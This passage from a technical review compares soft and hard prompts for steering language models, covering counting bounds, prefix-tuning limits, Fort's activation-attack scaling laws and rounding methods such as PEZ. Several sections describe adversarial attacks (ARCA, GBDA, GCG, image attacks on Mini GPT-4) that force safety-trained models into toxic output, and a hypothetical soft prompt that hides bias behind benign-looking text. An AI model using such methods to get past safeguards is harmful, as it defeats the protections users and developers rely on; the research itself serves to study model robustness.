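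The last layer turns this number, x, into a choice of token by giving token j the score (2a − 1)x + 1/4 − a², where a = (j − 1)/V. This score equals (x − 1/2)² − (x − a)², so it is highest for the token whose a is closest to x, which here is token 4. At the second position, the marker moves along, and the network reads 0.7 and outputs token 8.

A second construction does the same for replies to a query. If a query and its reply are one token each, from a vocabulary of V tokens, then V^V tables assign a reply to every query. One real token can select at most V of them, which for a vocabulary of ten is at most ten tables out of ten billion. A single free vector can select any table, because its first entry stores the reply to token 1, its second the reply to token 2, and so on.

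Petrov, Torr and Bibi chose the weights of these networks by hand, and they note that trained transformers don't work this way. The table construction needs vectors with one number for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, each vector would need 128,256 numbers, but the model's vectors have only 4,096. Evidence that trained models use the extra room in free vectors has to come from experiments such as the LLaMA-7B count or cramming.

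### What a prefix cannot change

The same paper proves a limit on free vectors. Suppose that position i in the text gives position j an attention weight of A(i, j). Now put a free vector in front of the text, and let a(i) be the weight that position i gives to it. The new weights within the text are

A′(i, j) = (1 − a(i)) × A(i, j).

The free vector adds a term to the sum by which softmax divides, but leaves the scores between text positions as they were. If a word gave weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three other words, and the vector takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their proportions stay the same. The layer's output at position i changes from t(i) to

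t′(i) = a(i) × v + (1 − a(i)) × t(i),

where v depends only on the free vector. The text affects how far the output moves towards v, but it can't affect the direction v itself. In the first attention layer, prompts of real tokens have the same limit.

With several free vectors, v can vary within a space with as many dimensions as there are vectors. But the models that Petrov, Torr and Bibi examined divided attention among the vectors in almost the same way for every input, so most of that space went unused. This may help explain why Li and Liang had earlier found that longer prefixes improved performance only up to a point. Performance peaked at 200 positions for summarisation and at ten for turning tables into sentences, then fell slightly.

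Petrov, Torr and Bibi tested the limit on a transformer with one layer and one head, which they trained to sort ten digits into ascending order. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 per cent accuracy, while tuning a one-vector prefix gave 0 per cent. The original network attended to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could make it attend to the largest first.

The result was very different when the network had seen the target task in training. Another small transformer was trained on four tasks in equal shares (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without being told which task to perform. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a deeper network, a prefix of 12 vectors produced a new combination, sorting up and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy, but reached only 1 per cent on a task that required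 counting how often each digit appeared. In a smaller network with the same training, LoRA reached 92 per cent on the counting task while changing exactly as many numbers as the 12-vector prefix contains.

This fits the experiments by Genewein and colleagues, where what a network had learned in training determined which coin-flipping tasks a prefix could reach. But it doesn't prove that free vectors can only select and combine existing skills. The exact formula for attention applies within one layer. That layer's altered outputs feed into the next, where they can change the attention weights. In a simplified two-layer calculation, the prefix can add terms to the score between two positions, but each term depends on only one of them. Retraining can also change how the score depends on both together.

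The paper's first version, from October 2023, called soft prompting and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full retraining. The abstract of the 2024 conference version softened this to "potentially less expressive". In a follow-up, the same three researchers showed that, for some pretrained weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function from sequences to sequences. With those weights, the prefix can do this without changing the attention pattern.

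*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the explanation more directly. It found that prefix-tuning changes the attention pattern of large language models considerably, and more so with longer prefixes, even though the tuned models performed badly. If so, an inability to change attention can't be why they performed badly. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a change. A long prefix can take most of the attention away from the text, which changes the overall pattern a great deal but keeps the proportions within the text the same in that layer. The measurements are therefore compatible with the formula on this point. Petrov, Torr and Bibi mostly used toy problems, so it remains open whether the formula explains failures in large models.

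### Finite vocabularies and positions

Ma, Xu and Cai (2025), in *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, show that whether a finite vocabulary is the basic obstacle for hard prompts depends on the model's ability to tell where each token stands in the prompt. They keep the weights of a single-layer transformer fixed and ask whether changing the context can make it a universal approximator, meaning that it can approximate any continuous function of a query vector x on a bounded domain to any accuracy.

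If the context may contain any vectors, the answer is yes. Each item in the context is a pair of vectors. For a simple form of attention, the first vector determines how strongly the item responds to x, and the second determines what it then adds to the output. The total is a sum of terms of the form

(output weight) × σ(input weight · x + bias),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. This is exactly the formula of a neural network with one hidden layer, and each item in the context acts as one hidden unit. Such networks can approximate any continuous function if they have enough units with suitable weights. The context can supply both.

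When the context is restricted to a finite vocabulary and the transformer has no positional encoding, which would tell it where each item stands, the output depends only on how often each vocabulary item appears. With a vocabulary of 100 items, the output is a sum of the same 100 terms however long the context is, and only the number of copies of each term can change. Ma and colleagues prove that universal approximation fails in this case. The reason is fairly clear from the formula, since combinations of 100 fixed functions can't come close to every continuous function.

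Positional encoding adds a different vector to an item at each position, so the same item acts as a different hidden unit in position 7 than in position 8. Given enough positions, a suitable encoding can provide the variety that the vocabulary lacks, and Ma and colleagues prove that universal approximation becomes possible again.

The theorem is consistent with the counting bound because it allows the context to be as long as necessary. At any fixed length, a finite vocabulary still gives a finite number of functions. The theorem covers only models with one layer, continuous outputs and a positional encoding added to the input, whereas many current language models use rotary encoding. It shows that a finite vocabulary does not by itself prevent universal approximation, but it does not show how long a prompt a real model would need.

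### What the bounds leave open for safety

Most behaviours that developers want to prevent are behaviour classes, so a prompt only has to produce one output in the class. The counting bound says that hard prompts of length k can produce at most V^k outputs, but any number of those, from none to all, could belong to an unwanted class.

The counting argument that rules out nearly every individual 12-token reply gives no reason to think that a particular three-token affirmative opening is out of reach. Of the 12-token replies, V^9 begin with that opening, and any of them would do. The prompt only has to produce the first three tokens, and there are V^7 times as many ten-token prompts as three-token openings.

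Even for exact strings, the bound offers limited protection. It limits the share of all possible strings that short prompts can reach, but does not distinguish memorised passages from random sequences of tokens. A few words may be enough to make a model recite a memorised passage, which would then be among the small share of reachable strings. The bound is informative for something like a random 50-token key generated after the model was trained. The chance that at least one ten-token prompt makes the model output that key under greedy decoding is at most V^(−40), or about 1 in 10^204. But a person who wanted the model to output the key could put it in a longer prompt, and would already have to know the key to recognise success.

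The theorems about many queries have a similar gap. They concern prompts that must be able to impose any set of answers, including meaningless ones, but making a model comply with many requests doesn't require that. Nobody can try all V^10 ten-token prompts, so showing that none of them produces a class of behaviour would take a proof about that model's weights.

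## How large is the gap when both are measured on the same model?

Counting arguments set upper limits on what each kind of prompt can do. Real models fall short of those limits, perhaps by different amounts for vectors and for tokens, so measuring the gap requires steering the same model both ways. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, did this with a model of 70 million weights. Forcing one chosen output token took about eight real tokens, compared with about 1/24 of a free vector.

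### A linear law for free vectors

Fort took a text of random tokens and changed the vectors that the embedding layer passes to the rest of the network at the first *a* positions. He calls these vectors activations. The change could be anything, so this amounts to choosing the vectors freely and counts as an embedding attack in the sense used here. He used 300 steps of gradient descent to try to make the model output a target string of *t* random tokens.

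Short targets mostly succeeded and long ones mostly failed. Fort defines t_max as the length at which the success rate drops to 50 per cent, and found that it grows in proportion to the number of vectors:

t_max = κ × a.

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one vector can force, about 128 for Pythia-1.4B. It is not entirely clear what Fort means by an attack succeeding half the time. In the text, he counts an attack as successful only if the model outputs the whole target, but his graph captions refer to the share of target tokens that the model got right. If the captions are correct, the model gets only half the tokens right in a target of length t_max, and κ overstates how much exact text a vector can force.

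In further runs, a single change had to serve *n* different texts, each with its own random target, or could alter only a fraction *f* of the numbers in each vector. The law then becomes

t_max = κ × f × a / n.

Twelve combinations of these settings on Pythia-1.4B fell close to this line. When the targets are arbitrary, the texts have to share the vector's capacity, so by the formula a vector that can force 128 tokens after one text can force about 16 after each of eight texts.

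On Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between the vector and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still force about eight target tokens.

### What the law predicts about other models

Fort derives κ by counting bits, as in the bound on cramming. With p bits per number, a vector offers d × p bits, and an output token takes log₂ V. Suppose that controlling one bit of output takes χ bits of input. Then χ × κ × log₂ V = d × p, so

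κ = (d × p) / (χ × log₂ V).

Pythia-70M has vectors of 512 numbers, and Fort's experiments used 16 bits for each number, so a vector holds 8,192 bits. The model's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so specifying one output token takes 15.6 bits, and a vector can specify at most 524 tokens. In the experiment, a vector forced 24.2 tokens, so the attack fell short of this limit by a factor, χ, of 21.7.

Such a vector has 2^8192 possible states, because it holds 512 numbers with 2^16 states each, but Fort's text gives 2^2048. The error doesn't affect the later formulas, which use the correct 8,192 bits.

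If χ were the same for every model, then for a fixed precision and vocabulary, κ would depend only on the size of the vectors. Fort tested this on eight models.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
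| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Fort calls χ "remarkably constant", at roughly 16 to 25. That description fits the Pythia models, but Microsoft's Phi-1 is far outside the range. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B all take vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet κ is three times as large for Pythia-1.4B as for Phi-1. Vector size explains part of the variation, and training or design must explain the rest.

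The value of χ also depends on how many bits are used to store each number. If the same attack used 32 bits per number instead of 16 and still forced 24 tokens, χ would double even though the model had not changed. Fort notes that a trained model probably doesn't use all 16 bits.

### Eight tokens against a twenty-fourth of a vector

To test real tokens on Pythia-70M, Fort took random texts of 40 tokens and replaced tokens at the start. At each position in turn, he tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target most likely, without revisiting earlier positions. He needed 11.7 replacements to succeed half the time with a one-token target, 16.7 with a two-token target and 33.4 with a four-token target.

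He combines these results into an average of 0.12 output tokens per replaced token, or about eight replaced tokens for each output token. The comparable figure for free vectors is 24.2 output tokens per vector. By this measure, one vector controls as many output tokens as about 200 replaced tokens (24.2 / 0.12).

The average seems to give the most weight to the least precise of the three results. Weighting by precision, as is usual, gives about 0.1, or ten replacements per output token, which would put the ratio nearer 240.

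The extra bits in a vector more than account for this ratio. If every bit were equally effective, one vector would have the same effect as 8,192 / 15.6, or 524 tokens. The measured ratio of 200 is smaller by a factor of 2.6. Fort writes in his list of contributions that the two attacks are "within a factor of 2" of each other per bit, but his table and its caption give 2.6, from a χ of 21.7 for vectors and 8.3 for tokens.

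Tokens therefore give more control per bit than free vectors do. Fort finds this natural because the model learned from tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors in training. The difference could also come from the assumption that all 16 bits in each number matter. If only about six of them had any effect, χ would be the same for vectors and tokens. Either way, a vector's larger capacity can account for the whole gap in this experiment. But the experiment used one small model, and the targets on the token side were at most four tokens long, so it is weak evidence for a general law.

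### When the search fails although a prompt exists

Fort used a simple search over tokens, and a better search might find shorter prompts. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had shown some months earlier, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), how badly such searches could perform.

In one test, two search methods, ARCA and GBDA, had 30 tokens with which to try to make chat models output toxic phrases of one to three tokens. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained against toxic output, ARCA succeeded in at most 8 per cent of cases and GBDA in about 1 per cent. Either Vicuna was that robust or the searches were poor.

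Carlini and colleagues built test cases that were guaranteed to have a solution. They took openings from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 output next. They then chose as the target an output that had appeared about once in a million tries, so random guessing could be expected to find a solution in about a million attempts.

ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these cases and GBDA 3.1 per cent. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, they solved 30.6 and 9.5 per cent. The low success rates against Vicuna were therefore very weak evidence of whether successful prompts existed.

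The same researchers then attacked models that accept images. In these models, an encoder turns the image into vectors that enter the language model as token embeddings do. The vectors change smoothly with the pixels, so gradient descent can optimize the image. This attack made all the models produce the chosen toxic output every time, within 500 steps.

The image and text experiments used different systems, so the comparison is imperfect. The closest match is Mini GPT-4, which contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged. Image attacks on Mini GPT-4 succeeded in 100 per cent of cases, while text attacks on Vicuna alone succeeded in at most 8 per cent. Carlini and colleagues took the image results as evidence that the models could produce the harmful behaviour, and conjectured that a better text search would also elicit it.

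Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues overcame these failures with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a stronger search that uses gradients to suggest token swaps. GCG made safety-trained models produce objectionable text, as the conjecture had predicted. This is evidence about classes of behaviour, but it doesn't settle how short a prompt can be and still produce an exact string.

Distance from the reply also made a large difference for tokens. On LLaMA, ARCA succeeded in 2 per cent of cases when its tokens came before the user's question and in 61 per cent when they came after it. In Fort's token experiment, dozens of fixed tokens often separated the replacement tokens from the target. This may have made tokens look weaker than they are, but Fort measured the effect of distance only for vectors.

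A counting argument still gives a lower bound on the ratio. For random targets, even a perfect search needs about one prompt token per output token to succeed half the time, because there are too few shorter prompts to cover the possible targets. If one vector can force 24 tokens on Pythia-70M, it therefore matches at least 24 real tokens, however good the token search becomes. The ratio could also exceed 200 if a better search over vectors found one that forces more tokens, up to a maximum of 524.

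### How often ten tokens can force one

GCG made it practical to test larger models. Bhargava and colleagues used it to look for prompts that would make a model output a single target token after a passage from Wikipedia. They used a simpler search, similar to Fort's, for prompts of one, two and three tokens, and then GCG for prompts of four, six, eight and ten. The table gives the share of targets they reached with ten tokens or fewer.

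| Target token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token, drawn at random | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The last row best matches Fort's experiment, which also used random targets. Fort needed 11.7 tokens to force one random token half the time, and Bhargava and colleagues did it 46 per cent of the time with ten. The agreement may be partly luck, but it is striking given that Falcon-7B has 100 times as many weights as Pythia-70M and Bhargava and colleagues used a stronger search.

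Likely tokens were easier to force overall, but among the random targets that the search reached, the prompt length needed hardly depended on the token's initial rank. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

In the tests on true next tokens, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially as prompts got longer. The experiments stopped at ten-token prompts, but if the trend continued, slightly longer prompts would produce most of the remaining targets. Bhargava and colleagues tested only single-token outputs, so they didn't measure how the prompt length needed grows with the length of the target.

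They also derived a condition that proves an output unreachable, for a single attention layer. The output at each text position is the sum of a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the prompt. To produce a desired output, the prompt has to cancel whatever component of the text's part points away from it. Let *s* be the size of this component when there is no prompt. A prompt of k vectors is too weak to cancel it if

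s > k × γ, with γ = (e^α / g) × σ × M.

Here M is the length of the longest prompt vector, σ is the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector, and g depends only on the text. The exponent α is proportional to M.

The condition applies to both hard and soft prompts, but M can differ between them. For real tokens it can't exceed the length of the longest row in the embedding matrix, while a free vector can be any length. If α is 5 for the longest token, a free vector twice as long makes γ about 300 times as large. In practice, Llama and many other models reduce this advantage by rescaling vectors to a standard length before attention. The condition also doesn't cover what later layers can do, so it can't rule out any output of a complete model.

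### How many tokens is a crammed vector worth?

Fort's comparison used targets of a few tokens. For long passages, a rough estimate is possible from the cramming experiments, which optimised one vector to reproduce a whole text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tarasov and colleagues measured an average information gain of 4,391 bits from one vector. At log₂ 128,256 bits per token, the vector is worth about

4,391 / 16.97 ≈ 259 tokens.

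A hard prompt would need about 259 tokens to supply the same information, even if it used every bit perfectly. The gain varied between passages by about 1,400 bits either way, or roughly 175 to 340 tokens.

Fort's results allow a check on this method. Random tokens carry the full log₂ V bits each, so his κ directly gives the number of tokens that one vector is equivalent to. He found a κ of 128 for Pythia-1.4B. For the same size of Pythia, Tarasov and colleagues measured information gains equivalent to 105 tokens with their direct search and 120 with their modified one. This is good agreement, given that the two experiments used different kinds of text and different tests of success.

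The estimate of 259 tokens is an average-case figure. If a passage is sampled at random from Llama's own predictions, the chance that it has at least 4,391 bits of surprisal and that some 249-token prompt produces it under greedy decoding is at most about 1 in 10^50. So for nearly all sampled passages with that much surprisal, no prompt even ten tokens shorter than the estimate would work.

Real texts are not random draws, however, and a very short prompt may be enough to produce a particular one, either because the model has memorised it or because it follows a simple rule. A chat model can write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000, for example, in response to a one-line request. The estimate also assumes that the model uses every bit of the prompt perfectly. If Llama needed 8.3 bits of prompt for each bit of output, as Pythia-70M did in Fort's test, steering it to such a passage would take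 about 2,150 tokens, which is more than the passages' average length of 1,438 tokens.

### Asking the model to repeat the text

Nobody would need a 2,150-token prompt, because anyone who has the text can put it in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If the request takes 20 tokens, a 1,438-token passage needs a prompt of 1,458 tokens.

For exact strings, vectors and tokens differ mostly in how long the input must be. One vector can make Llama-3.1-8B output a typical passage of about 1,400 tokens. A prompt of real tokens that produces the same passage very probably exists, and the shortest one has between roughly 259 and 1,460 tokens. Fort's rate of eight prompt tokens per output token can't hold for long targets in a model that copies reliably, because asking the model to repeat the target takes barely more than one prompt token per output token.

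A model can't always copy a text from its prompt. A small model may lose its place, and a safety-trained model may refuse to repeat some texts. The prompt and the copy must also fit into the context window together. If prompt length is tightly limited, a string that can be produced from one free vector may not be token-reachable, because a prompt containing the text can take up several hundred positions.

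Because a model can repeat text from its prompt, we learn little about the model from the existence of a prompt that produces a given output. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for a common definition of memorisation, under which a model has memorised a training text if some prompt makes it output that text. The prompt may contain the text, so a model that is good at repeating could count as having memorised all its training data.

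### Texts with prompts shorter than themselves

Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore ask how short the prompt can be. They define the adversarial compression ratio of a text as

ACR = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it),

under greedy decoding. In their experiments, a training text counts as memorised if its ratio is above 1. Repetition can't reach that mark, because the prompt contains the whole text and the request as well. For the 1,438-token passage with a 20-token request, the ratio would be 0.99.

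Finding the shortest prompt exactly is infeasible, so the researchers searched with GCG, starting with five tokens, removing one after each success and adding five after each failure. The prompts they found give an upper limit on the shortest length, so the true ratio may be higher than measured.

They ran the test on Pythia models, whose training data is public. The results for four kinds of text were very different:

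- Among 100 famous quotations, the average ratio for Pythia-1.4B was 1.17, and 47 per cent of the quotations had a ratio above 1.
- Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data also had prompts shorter than themselves. These were mostly stock sentences that appear many times on the internet.
- No sentence from Associated Press articles published after the models' training had a shorter prompt that the search could find.
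- The same was true of 100 strings of random tokens, between 3 and 17 tokens long.

GCG could also make the models output the unseen and random strings, but only with prompts at least as long as the strings. When ChatGPT reworded the famous quotations, the average ratio fell to 0.68, and the share with a ratio above 1 fell to 11 per cent. So the short prompts depend largely on the exact wording, not just on the idea. Larger Pythia models had higher ratios.

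The result for random strings is expected from counting alone. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, at most one random string in 50,000 has a prompt shorter than itself, so even a perfect search would be very unlikely to find one among 100.

The news sentences contain little enough information that short prompts for them could exist. In the cramming experiments, ordinary prose had roughly four bits of surprisal per token under Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, a 20-token sentence has about 80 bits, which just over five prompt tokens could specify if they used their full capacity. The search found no prompt shorter than 20 tokens, but it may have missed some. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a gradient-free random search, they got slightly worse prompts but the same pattern across the four kinds of text.

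Fort's measurements suggest another reason. If controlling one bit of output takes about eight bits of prompt, 80 bits of surprisal would need about 40 prompt tokens, and repeating the sentence takes fewer. A prompt could then be shorter than the text only if the text had less than about two bits of surprisal per token. Unseen prose has more than that, but a memorised quotation can have far less, because the model can predict most of it after the first few words. The two-bit threshold is only approximate, since the figure of eight comes from a much smaller model and a cruder search.

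Free vectors can have only a small advantage over real tokens in eliciting memorised text. Adding two optimised tokens to an ordinary request for a famous quotation was enough to make Llama-2-7B-chat produce one in full.

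## Why does rounding a continuous prompt to real tokens fail?

Anyone who can set a model's input vectors can usually use gradient descent to find a soft prompt that works, but most users can only send text. The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is projection, or rounding, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, write that the resulting text is gibberish to a human reader. Adding it before the input also gives none of the improvement that the soft prompt gave.

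Rounding fails partly because a token carries so little information. A vector trained to encode a passage for Llama-3.1-8B accounts for about 4,400 bits, while the token it rounds to can specify at most 17. But soft prompts for tasks that need far less information, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, also fail when rounded. The rest of the failure comes from the geometry of the embedding space.

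### The cell around each token

Projection turns a vector p into the token i whose embedding is closest to p. The points that round to a token form a region around its embedding, called the token's cell. The cells of all V tokens fill the space and form a Voronoi diagram.

Infinitely many points round to each token. Khashabi and colleagues prove this by taking the distance r from a token's embedding to the nearest other embedding. Any point within r/2 of the token's embedding is closer to it than to any other, so it rounds to that token. Rounding treats each vector in a prompt separately, so infinitely many soft prompts of L vectors round to any given text of L tokens. The model can respond differently to each of these prompts, but rounding turns them all into the same text.

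Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of four tokens, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Rounding picks the nearest token, so any point with both coordinates below 0.5 rounds to (0, 0). Suppose gradient descent finds a vector at (0.4, 0.4) that produces the desired behaviour and still works if moved by up to 0.2 in any direction, but no further. Rounding moves it to (0, 0), a distance of √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57. This is almost three times the tolerance, so the token doesn't produce the behaviour.

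Suppose the token at (1, 1) also works. It is 0.85 from the optimised vector, further than any other token, so someone trying tokens in order of distance would reach it last. The failed projection therefore doesn't show that no token works. In the coin-flip experiments by Genewein and colleagues, however, no hard prefix of six flips gave optimal predictions, so rounding their soft prefix could not have worked. Because projection fails in both situations, distinguishing them requires a search over real tokens or a proof.

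The rounding error grows with the number of dimensions. An error of 0.4 in each coordinate moves a vector a distance of 0.57 in two dimensions and 25.6 in 4,096. The error a prompt can tolerate may grow too, so the ratio of the two has to be measured. Longer prompts are harder to round because all their vectors have to survive rounding. If each of 20 vectors had an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving, the whole prompt would survive only 12 per cent of the time.

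### One text, many tasks

Two soft prompts that round to the same text could do much the same thing, in which case the text would at least describe them. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi and colleagues tested this by choosing a text unrelated to a task and looking for a soft prompt that did the task well and still rounded to that text.

They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights, and five datasets on which the model had to classify short texts. The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks, such as combining two facts into a conclusion, and 30 were random passages from a large text collection, including a line of computer code. For each pair of task and text, the researchers started the soft prompt at the embeddings of the target text and minimised

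task loss + γ × (squared distance from the target text's embeddings) / L.

The second term keeps the soft prompt close to the text, and γ sets how strongly. The main experiments used γ = 0.01. For comparison, the researchers also tuned soft prompts of the same length with γ = 0, which removes the second term. The table gives averages over all the target texts and three random seeds. Word overlap is an F1 score, which is 100 per cent when the rounded soft prompt has exactly the same words as the target text.

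| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without the distance term | Accuracy with it | Relative loss | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, good or bad | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | News stories, four topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
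| TREC | Questions, six types of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On four of the five datasets, the overlap averaged at least 94 per cent, and accuracy fell by at most 2 per cent in relative terms. On TREC, the overlap was 86 per cent and the loss was slightly larger. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective soft prompts are hard to learn for TREC in the first place.

An overlap of 94 per cent usually means that one word of the rounded text is wrong, and that word may carry some information about the task. In published examples for SST-5, the wrong word was often "terrible", which is relevant to grading reviews. In an example for AGNews it was "Category". But the prompts didn't need such a word to perform well, since other examples matched their target text exactly and still reached 51.2 per cent on SST-5 and 89.2 per cent on AGNews.

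The researchers also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and repeated the experiment with these as the target texts. The average loss was 1.6 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for the unrelated texts. If the text near a soft prompt affected what the prompt could do, the correct descriptions should have produced a smaller loss.

The choice of text did have a small effect. Instructions for a different task reduced accuracy more than random passages on all five datasets, with average losses of about 2.2 per cent for the instructions and 0.6 per cent for the passages. Perhaps a soft prompt that stays close to an instruction has to counteract some of that instruction's effect.

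Short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60 per cent, probably because so few vectors can't both do the task and stay near a given text. With 14 or more, nearly the whole text matched and accuracy hardly fell.

Making a prompt round to a chosen text reduced accuracy less in larger models. With overlap above 98 per cent on SST-2, the relative loss in accuracy was 1.2 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) and 0.2 per cent for the largest (1.5 billion). Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to depth, because a soft prompt enters before the first layer and each layer can amplify small differences in the input. But the larger GPT-2 models also have longer vectors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of having more numbers to adjust.

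These results show why rounding fails. The cells around one text contain soft prompts for grading reviews, sorting news and recognising questions, and rounding turns all of them into that text. *Prompt Waywardness* reports accuracy for the soft prompts but not for the rounded texts, though a line of code would be unlikely to make GPT-2 grade film reviews.

This also means that reading a soft prompt's nearest tokens is not a reliable way to check it. Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The company shows its customers the rounded text, which describes a fair ranking, but the vectors put a minority group at a disadvantage. The customers might not notice if their test cases include nobody from that group.

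The proof assumes that projection picks the nearest token, but the experiments used the token with the highest dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The two rules can disagree. In the two-dimensional example, the dot products of (0.4, 0.4) with the four tokens are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so the dot-product rule picks (1, 1), which happens to be the token that works, rather than the nearest token, (0, 0). Under the dot product, some tokens may have no cell. A fifth token at (0.5, 0.5) would never be picked, because its product is always the average of the products for the four corners. This difference doesn't affect the measured overlaps, but the claim that every text has infinitely many soft prompts is proved only for projection by distance.

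### Where optimised vectors end up

*Prompt Waywardness*, by Khashabi and colleagues, shows that good soft prompts exist very close to ordinary text, but optimisation that doesn't penalise distance from text may end up elsewhere. *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, finds that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. It concludes that comparing a soft prompt directly with text may be misleading. The two findings are compatible because Khashabi and colleagues started each search at a text and penalised any move away from it.

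A soft prompt can be far from any real text. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a personal project page, describes a soft prompt trained to make a model answer concisely. The tokens nearest to it included "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean. All had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.09, which is an angle of about 85 degrees, nearly a right angle.

Chance alone would give almost as close a match. Among 128,256 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to a given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. The comparison is rough because real token embeddings are not spread at random, and the result comes from only one soft prompt. But if that prompt is typical, the nearest token is hardly nearer than the rest, and rounding picks a token almost arbitrarily.

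Patel and colleagues give two likely reasons for the failure of rounding. First, even a large vocabulary is sparse in a space with so many dimensions, so a soft prompt is probably far from any token. Second, training uses only token embeddings as input. Nothing in training makes the network behave smoothly between them, so its output may change abruptly over short distances. The cramming experiments support this second reason, because points on the straight line between two working vectors gave errors. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in reasoning models, the distance from a learned vector to the nearest tokens was often larger than the error the vector could tolerate.

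### Rounding at every step

Rounding after every step of gradient descent, instead of only at the end, keeps the search on real tokens, but a small step rounds back to the token it started from. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the search starts at (0, 0) and the gradient step leads to (0.3, 0.3). That point rounds back to (0, 0), the next step is the same, and the search makes no progress. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods could stall in this way when the nearest tokens were far away, and that avoiding it could take a lot of tuning of the step size.

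Their own method, PEZ, rounds the soft prompt to compute the gradient but doesn't throw the soft prompt away. If p is the soft prompt, Proj(p) the rounded version and η the step size, each step is

p ← p − η × (gradient of the loss at Proj(p)).

The first step moves the soft prompt from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.3). This still rounds to (0, 0), so the gradient is the same, and the second step moves the soft prompt to (0.6, 0.6). This rounds to (1, 1), which works. Small steps now add up until they cross into another cell. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can only take a few values. In those networks, keeping a continuous copy of the weights gives better accuracy than rounding the weights themselves at each step.

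PEZ gives up a reliable search direction. The gradient at a token describes how the loss changes very close to that token, but PEZ uses it to move to other tokens some distance away, where the loss may be higher. It therefore makes sense to keep the best prompt found rather than the last one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), a comparison of methods for finding text prompts, ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and kept the prompt with the highest score.

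PEZ did well at describing pictures. Wen and colleagues took 100 images from each of four collections and optimised eight tokens per image to score highly on CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches a picture. They then gave these tokens to the image generator Stable Diffusion and measured how similar the new picture was to the original, using a larger version of CLIP. On images from LAION, a collection scraped from the internet, the similarity averaged 0.697. A popular tool scored 0.707, but it used about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a bank of more than 100,000 phrases.

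Soft prompts of eight vectors scored only 0.408 and did worse than PEZ on all four collections. This result differs from the earlier ones on free vectors because the test measured transfer. Wen and colleagues optimised the prompts against CLIP's score and then used them in an image generator, and the soft prompts transferred poorly even though the two systems share a text encoder. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to have kept it from exploiting peculiarities of CLIP. Longer hard prompts began to exploit them too. Above about 16 tokens, CLIP's score kept improving but the generated pictures did not.

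Restricting the search to tokens can help when a prompt has to work in a second system, but it can only be a limitation for the system used in the optimisation, because every hard prompt is also a soft prompt.

Results on language tasks are more mixed. Wen and colleagues report that PEZ beat other text-optimisation methods on classification tasks, and that its prompts transferred well between language models. Patel and colleagues tried PEZ with Google's T5-small on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The best soft prompts of 20 and 100 vectors reached 62 per cent accuracy in five trials. PEZ reached 38 per cent, the same as no prompt.

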